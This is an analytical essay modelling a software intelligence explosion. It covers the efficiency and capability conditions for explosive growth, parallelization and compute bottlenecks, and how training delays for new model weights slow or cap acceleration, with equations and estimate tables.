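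Some measures, however, can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, it completes an average of 10, then 100, then 1,000 tasks per error. If the error rate reaches zero, that number becomes infinite, but the AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is one of these measures, since an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at work that no program can check.

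He suggests that leading laboratories should have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training with reinforcement learning. Burtsev also lists the length of the development cycle among the quantities researchers need to measure.

The pace of progress alone may give little warning of a singularity. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who knows the initial pace, sees every improvement as it arrives and tries to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% chance of error. In their model without a delay, if each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs to see nine improvements. That takes 17 months on average, which leaves less than two months before the singularity. If each improvement adds only 1%, the observer can decide after about seven months, ten months before the singularity.

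Public information is far from this ideal. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that early transparency laws do not focus on such automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that most existing data are capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much of their research companies have automated. It is unclear even whether generation times are getting shorter or longer. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes AI design cycles as getting shorter, while Epoch AI's estimates show training runs getting longer each year. Both could be true if companies train several models in parallel.

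To calculate a generation time, a regulator would need to know when a laboratory finalized a model's methods, when training ended and when the model began doing research, which a list of release dates would not show. It would also need separate figures for harness changes, post-training and new base models, since an average across all three could fall just because the laboratory updated its prompts more often.

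## More copies or better researchers: Tadepalli's two conditions

The growth law treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Karthik Tadepalli objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, a software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency gains and capability gains. Efficiency gains increase the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, while capability gains increase the share of research tasks that AI can do.

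These definitions differ slightly from everyday usage. If an AI starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as an efficiency gain, because AI could already write code. So quantity can still substitute for quality within a single task. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would also count only as more efficient at that task, so Tadepalli's model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment.

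### Two ceilings on research

The model keeps the growth law but replaces labor with research output, R:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

As before, λ describes crowding and β describes how much harder ideas become to find. AI can do a share α of the many tasks in research, and people must do the rest. The number of human researchers, L, and the number of chips are fixed. X is the amount of AI labor the chips supply, measured in human researchers.

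Better technology increases AI labor and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A 1% rise in A raises X by η% and shrinks 1 − α by μ%:

X = constant × A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

The last symbol, σ, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. If σ is 0, the extra work doesn't help, and research moves only as fast as its slowest task. Tadepalli assumes that σ is between 0 and 1, so extra work on other tasks helps, but never enough to remove a bottleneck.

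The efficiency condition follows from the total supply of labor. Research output cannot exceed L + X, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. With R proportional to A^η, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λη−β). It keeps rising only if

λη > β

The capability condition follows from the tasks left to people. Suppose that σ is 0, AI labor is unlimited and people must still do a tenth of the tasks. Researchers who used to cover all the tasks can concentrate on that tenth, so research goes ten times as fast, but no faster. For other values of σ, the most research the laboratory can do is

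L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

This ceiling grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). The growth rate of A is then at most proportional to A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β), which keeps rising only if

λμ > (1 − σ)β

In the long run, research output grows as fast as the slower-growing of the two ceilings, so meeting both conditions is also enough for an explosion.

The table shows the research output Tadepalli's formula gives when σ is 0.61, as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

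| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 100 times human labor | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 | 52 | 59 |
| 95% | 91 | 510 | 1,400 |
| 99% | 101 | 960 | 7,800 |

If AI can do 80% of the tasks, a hundredfold gain in efficiency less than doubles research output, because people still have to do the other 20%. If AI labor stays at 100 times human labor, raising AI's share of tasks from 80% to 99% triples output. Automation beyond 99% adds nothing, because it only spreads the same AI labor over more tasks.

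### Estimating the two returns

Each condition holds when its left-hand side divided by its right-hand side exceeds 1. Tadepalli calls these ratios the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β). He estimates them from growth rates, assuming that research and technology both grew steadily in recent years.

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli pools four estimates of software progress, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running openly available models, and finds that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research input, measured by staff at leading laboratories, grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

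Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He uses the tasks in METR's test suite to estimate how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. Under his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people do half the work today, two doublings reduce their share to 20% and then to 8%.

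Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, and only that share counts here because larger training budgets would not contribute to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. With σ at 0.61, the value used in *GATE*, the capability returns are 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range meant to cover the published evidence.

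| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

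Efficiency returns of 1.07 would also make any explosion very gradual. Once human work was no longer the bottleneck, efficiency would have to double about 15 times before the pace of progress doubled, even without crowding. Davidson's central estimate in his retraining calculation was five doublings. At the top of Tadepalli's interval, fewer than two would be enough.

### How much the estimates can bear

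The efficiency estimate is close enough to 1 that small changes in method matter. Tadepalli measures research input by staff alone. If he also counted the compute used for experiments, it would have grown by 1.15 a year on the logarithmic scale, and the efficiency returns would be 0.80. His simulations include the 1.15 figure only as the top of the range for growth in research input.

The capability estimate has more room for error but uses weaker data. The data come from 96 tasks with measured human completion times. Only 15 of the tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. METR chose these tasks to test AI, not to represent the work of an AI laboratory. A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Choosing between two research proposals may take an hour, but models still do it worse than experienced researchers.

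No direct estimate of σ exists either. If σ were 0, the capability returns would fall to about 1.35. Using the lowest estimate of how much work each doubling of the time horizon automates would reduce them by about as much. Both changes together would lower them to about 0.5, so it would take more than one unfavorable assumption to make capability the bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

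### Which gains need new weights?

In Tadepalli's model, a rise in A immediately improves the AI labor on every chip. The model includes only inference compute, so AI researchers never wait for a training run or compete with one for chips.

Tadepalli does not say which gains need new weights. The evidence on harnesses and training suggests that capability gains usually do, because a model that cannot do a task at all generally needs further training. There are exceptions, such as a better memory that lets an agent finish a longer project. Efficiency gains can come with or without new weights. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or find a cheaper way to run the large one.

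Jaffe and Sherburn give two examples of improvement without new weights. A small change to their harness made better use of prompt caching, which saves a model from processing the same text again. The change cut the cost of running the AI that directs the research about fivefold without affecting its measured performance. In another test, they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised the total cost by 53% and made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means it may not have improved efficiency.

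If this answer is right, a laboratory mostly moves along one row of the table of research output between model releases, and moves down to the next row when it has a new model. With 80% of tasks automated, better harnesses and cheaper inference soon stop helping because people are the bottleneck, but with 99% automated, they can raise output many times over before the next model arrives. Waiting for new weights would therefore hold research back most while people still do a substantial part of it.

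Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to expect uneven progress. They think AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as faster inference, and less with new architectures. Some of these improvements have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Progress could then accelerate for a while and stall until AI got better at the harder work, which is also more likely to need new weights.

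Tadepalli's efficiency returns also don't show that an explosion could run on existing weights alone. His data on running costs come largely from new models, and the other estimates he pools measure training. With returns of 1.07, gains to existing weights would be too small to sustain an explosion if more than about 7% of efficiency progress needed a new model. Gains that depend on training can still contribute to an explosion, but they arrive later. Every explosion in Tadepalli's model is singular, but a fixed training delay would rule out a singularity, as it does in Li and colleagues' model.

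### How far research can be divided

Efficiency gains make it possible to run more copies of an AI researcher, but more copies speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Two teams that write the same paper are no more useful than one, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

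The growth law allows for some of this through λ, but under it, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast even if λ is low. Trammell finds this implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

AI research has the same problem. Many experiments have steps that must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

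Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a laboratory can use at once, which rises with what he calls parallelization technology. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of researchers, nothing changes. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may produce faster exponential growth without lasting acceleration. In terms of the growth law, the ceiling adds a third condition like Tadepalli's two. If the ceiling grows in proportion to A^ω, acceleration can last only if λω > β.

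Nobody knows how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see at what number extra agents stop helping and how far better coordination tools raise that number. His example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents. Some of these tools should be quick to introduce, because a new way of organizing agents is largely a change of harness that a laboratory could apply to models already in use.

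The best reply, which Trammell partly makes himself, is that AI researchers can get better as well as more numerous. A better researcher may need fewer rounds of trial and error, while adding copies may not reduce them. The *TasteVal* results support this, because Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than the best human experts without running experiments in parallel. Trammell also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same weights and share everything they read and write. He thinks this could raise the ceiling a great deal once, but a fast-growing population could still reach it. Copies with identical weights also share the same biases, so they tend to miss the same ideas.

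### Do experiments hold researchers back?

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments use. This omission could be serious. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will eventually gain little from more AI researchers.

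Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and research staff can replace each other. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when the relative price of compute falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and staff are substitutes, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as in the growth law. If it is below 1, they are complements, and an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

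Their first estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers close substitutes. The second estimate, which counts experiments near the size of the largest models, is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

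The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This is very different from the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's compute for research and development. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

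Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This does not increase the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, but Forethought doubts that these are a bottleneck. The world could run fewer of them over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. If they were a bottleneck, Forethought argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

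This is a good argument against a strict limit on near-frontier experiments, but the past decade is an imperfect guide to an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips. Companies were adding chips throughout that decade, and researchers running small experiments can miss an invention like the Transformer, which helps most at large scale.

Forethought also notes that estimates from other industries imply implausibly tight limits. With an elasticity of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make AI progress only about six times faster. Forethought's best guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, is that progress could speed up at least thirtyfold before compute becomes a hard limit. On that view, the compute bottleneck matters little early in an explosion but could stop it later.

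Training delays affect experiments less than they affect AI researchers. An experiment that trains a small model from scratch can use the latest training method immediately, while the AI that designed the experiment may still be running on weights trained months earlier.

Better researchers also get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn add their measured trend in experimental efficiency to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which had treated AI progress only as a source of more research labor. With this addition, progress is self-sustaining over most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. But the calculation assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research spending goes to human researchers. If a third of it does, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments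 take more than about 30% of spending.

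## The cases compared in one growth model

The table compares the ways of upgrading AI researchers. Arrival times are measured from when someone has a working idea and assume today's training and manufacturing methods.

| Upgrade | Built into | Time to arrive | Do running copies benefit? | More copies or better ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and programs from other instances | Shared files | Minutes | Yes, on similar tasks | Better |
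| Better prompts, tools or memory | Harness | Hours to days | Yes | Better, and more if tasks take fewer tokens |
| Cheaper inference | Software that runs the model | Hours to weeks | Yes | More, or faster |
| Further post-training | Weights | Several weeks | No, a new version replaces them | Mostly better |
| New base model | Weights | About four months or more | No, a new version replaces them | Better, but fewer if it costs more to run |
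| New chip design, existing process | Chips | Up to a year, then 6 to 8 months to reach half the stock | Only those that move to new chips | More, or faster |
| New manufacturing process | Factories and chips | Two to five years, then as above | Only those that move to new chips | More, or faster |

The growth law does not account for the last column. Chan and colleagues think it possible that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If so, upgrades that need new weights are worth more than the growth law implies, and waiting for them slows progress more.

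The two models below are new and deliberately simple. In one, every improvement arrives late, and in the other, only part of it does.

### Steady growth with a delay

Suppose that AI does all the research and that each improvement in software efficiency, A, reaches the AI researchers T months after its discovery. If λ and β are both 1, the growth law becomes

dA/dt = k A(t−T)

where k sets the pace of research. If A grows at a constant rate g, then A was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT) when the AI researchers' methods were new. Dividing both sides by A gives

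g = k e^(−gT)

Without a delay, g equals k. The table assumes that A would then double every three months.

| Delay | Doubling time | AI researchers' quality relative to current methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 100% |
| One week | 3.2 months | 95% |
| Three months | 4.7 months | 64% |
| Six months | 6 months | 50% |
| One year | 8.2 months | 36% |

The six-month row is easy to check. If A doubles every six months and the AI researchers are six months behind, they are half as good as current methods allow. They make progress at half the pace, so the doubling time lengthens from three months to six, as assumed.

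A delay reduces growth by a larger factor when research is fast. Suppose k rises tenfold, perhaps because ideas turn out to be easier to find. Without a delay, growth would be ten times faster. With a three-month delay, the doubling time falls from 4.7 to 1.4 months, so growth is only 3.4 times faster.

In Phelps's model, a delay lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because progress comes from outside the economy. The same would be true here if people did all the research and software efficiency doubled every three months. Models with six-month-old methods would always be a quarter as good as current methods allow, but their quality would also double every three months, a 256-fold gain in two years. When the models do the research, a six-month delay reduces the two-year gain to 16-fold.

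### The gap widens as progress speeds up

Growth in that model is steady, so the AI researchers stay a fixed percentage behind. If progress accelerates, they fall further behind. The vintage formula for average quality shows this for chips. The world's average AI chip in 2025 was 78% as good as the best, with new chips improving at a rate γ of 29% a year. If γ doubles, the ratio falls to 64%, and if it doubles again, to 47%. Over the two doublings, the lag in time shrinks from ten months to eight, but new chips improve more in each month.

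The formula assumes that γ has been constant for a long time. While γ is rising, the gap is smaller than the formula gives for the current γ, because most chips in use were made when progress was slower. The gap still widens, because a chip of any given age is further behind the newest one than a chip of that age used to be. Only faster growth in the number of chips, or faster retirement of old ones, can offset this.

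The same effect is stronger for weights. The base model with seven-month-old methods embodied about a third of the training efficiency its developer had discovered. If efficiency doubled twice as fast and the delay stayed the same, the model would embody only about an eighth.

### Two channels

In practice, some of each gain reaches AI researchers at once and the rest has to wait. Let S be the level of software knowledge. Suppose that a 1% rise in S raises AI labor by a% immediately, through better harnesses and cheaper inference, and by another b% after a delay of T, through new weights. With the number of chips fixed,

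dS/dt = k S^(1−β) [S(t)^a S(t−T)^b]^λ

If a is 1 and b is 0, this is the growth law with L = C·A. If a is 0 and b is 1, it is the model of Li and colleagues, in which every improvement takes effect only after a delay.

To see when growth accelerates, suppose that it doesn't, and that S grows at a constant rate g. Then S(t−T) is S(t) times e^(−gT), and the equation gives

(1/S) dS/dt = k e^(−λbgT) S^(λ(a+b)−β)

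The left side is g, which is constant by assumption. But if λ(a+b) is greater than β, the right side keeps rising with S, so steady growth is impossible and the growth rate must keep rising. The delay slows this rise but doesn't change the condition.

The condition for singular growth follows from the argument used for Li and colleagues' model. Within any period of length T, the delayed channel depends only on values that S has already had, so it can multiply progress by no more than a constant, M:

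dS/dt ≤ M S^(1+λa−β)

If λa is no greater than β, the exponent is at most 1, so S grows at most exponentially during each period and never becomes infinite. If λa is greater than β, the immediate channel can produce a singularity even if the weights never improve.

| Condition | Growth with a fixed delay |
|---|---|
| λ(a+b) below β | Slows down |
| λ(a+b) equal to β | Exponential |
| λ(a+b) above β, but λa not above β | Superexponential, never infinite |
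| λa above β | Singular |

If a and b add up to 1, the last row requires a to exceed 1/r, where r is the returns to software research, λ/β. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. More than 83% of each gain would have to reach existing AI researchers immediately if r is 1.2, and more than 53% if r is 1.9. The estimated share of past algorithmic gains that did not need a new base model is roughly 22% to 45%. This includes gains from reinforcement learning, which still needs new weights. That share suggests superexponential growth without a singularity, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a larger immediate share.

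### A worked example

Let β and λ be 1, a be 0.4 and b be 0.8. The two channels add up to 1.2, above 1, while the immediate channel alone is below 1, so growth is superexponential but not singular. Without a delay, the pace of progress would double every five doublings of S, the same as Davidson's central estimate.

The table shows how long S takes to reach various levels if its initial pace would double it in three months. It assumes that S was constant before the start, so the first improved weights arrive one full delay after the start.

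| | No delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8.0 months | 9.6 months | 11.8 months |
| 100-fold | 13.0 months | 16.2 months | 20.9 months |
| 1,000-fold | 16.2 months | 20.8 months | 27.7 months |
| Infinite | 21.6 months | never | never |
| Doubling time at 1,000-fold | 0.7 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |

With a three-month delay, progress accelerates slowly, and after more than two years it is less than twice as fast as at the start. Without a delay, it would be four times as fast as at the start by the time S had risen a thousandfold.

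The growth pattern in the distant future is easier to see with a change of variable. Let y = S^0.6. The equation becomes

dy/dt = 0.6 k y(t−T)^(4/3)

Once y is growing very fast, nearly all of its current value comes from the most recent growth, so log y is roughly 4/3 of what it was one delay earlier. Since log S is proportional to log y, it also grows by about a third per generation. In general, it is multiplied by

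R = λb / (β − λa)

for each delay, provided that λa is below β. R corresponds to the reproduction number in Burtsev's model, where the growth rate approaches ln(R) divided by the delay when a lot of research happens within each delay.

This limit is a poor guide to the first few years. With the three-month delay, log S grows by 19% between months 24 and 27, well short of a third. S would have to be astronomically large for that gap to become small.

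### If training gets faster

A delay that keeps shrinking can allow a singularity even if λa is not greater than β, as Ord's theorem implies.

Suppose the laboratory uses some of its gains in training efficiency to shorten training runs, as in Forethought's retraining calculation. If it uses one-ninth of the gains this way, on a logarithmic scale, the delayed channel weakens from 0.8 to about 0.71, and the two channels sum to 1.11. Research and training then both double in speed every nine doublings of S. If training took no time, research would double in speed every five. After a thousandfold improvement in S, a three-month delay falls to about six weeks.

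If the laboratory could continue this forever, the delays would add up to a finite time and growth would be singular. A laboratory that used more than a quarter of its training gains this way would end the acceleration, because the two channels would no longer add up to more than 1. If the delay stopped shrinking at a minimum, say one month, the results for a fixed delay would apply from then on.

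### If the immediate gains run out

The worked example needs both channels for superexponential growth. Suppose better harnesses and cheaper inference can raise AI labor at most tenfold. With a at 0.4, they reach that limit when S has risen about 316-fold, which takes two years with a three-month delay. After that, a is effectively 0. The delayed channel alone has a strength of 0.8, which is below 1, so growth starts to slow immediately. Superexponential growth would continue only if λb by itself were greater than β.

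Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A low ceiling can cause one, and so can a second process that AI does not improve. Suppose that two necessary steps in a task use the same amount of computing. If AI reduces the computing for one step to almost nothing, the other step still uses half of the original total, so overall efficiency can at most double. A better harness may face this limit if most of the computing goes into running the model itself.

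In Burtsev's model, a new architecture or training method can extend the range of possible improvements, so self-amplifying progress may come in several spurts. A new base model might similarly extend the range of possible harness improvements if it can use kinds of memory or tools that the old one could not.

The two-channel equation multiplies the channels together, so enough immediate progress can make up for old weights. This may overstate what immediate progress can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, efficiency gains cannot make up indefinitely for tasks that only people can do. If AI can take over those tasks only with new weights, the weights already trained or in training set a ceiling on research output for the next T months. With a fixed delay, growth could then never be singular, even if efficiency gains were immediate and very large.

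### If the laboratory adds chips

More chips mean more AI labor, which raises k. Neither condition depends on k, so a single large purchase of chips speeds up progress without changing its form. Doubling the chips would double k if λ is 1. With a fixed delay, growth would then speed up by less than a factor of two, because the weights would fall further behind.

Steady growth in the number of chips can sustain progress that would otherwise slow down. If λ(a+b) is below β and the number of chips grows at a constant rate c, software eventually grows at the rate

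g = λc / (β − λ(a+b))

In the example with the immediate channel used up, software's eventual growth rate is 5c. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If the laboratory's research computing kept up that pace, its software would eventually double about every six weeks. The delay does not appear in the formula, so Phelps's result applies again. A longer delay lowers the level of software at each date but not its eventual growth rate, because growth now depends on chips from outside the loop.

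Better AI may also increase the supply of chips by earning the revenue that pays for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could sustain acceleration even without better algorithms, if the revenue bought enough training compute and the resulting models earned enough additional revenue. This would add a third channel to the two-channel model, with a much longer delay because factories and data centers take time to build. If a 1% rise in S eventually led to e% more chips, growth would be superexponential when λ(a+b+e) exceeded β. With the immediate channel used up, e would have to be above 0.2. Because of the delay, the third channel could restore acceleration but could not make growth singular.

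New models can use up the added chips if they need more computing to run. Burtsev considers a scenario in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI and available capacity grows by about 28% a year. Capacity never limits progress if it is eight times what is needed when human-level AI arrives, but if it is only twice what is needed, a shortage delays superintelligence even though the software is ready.
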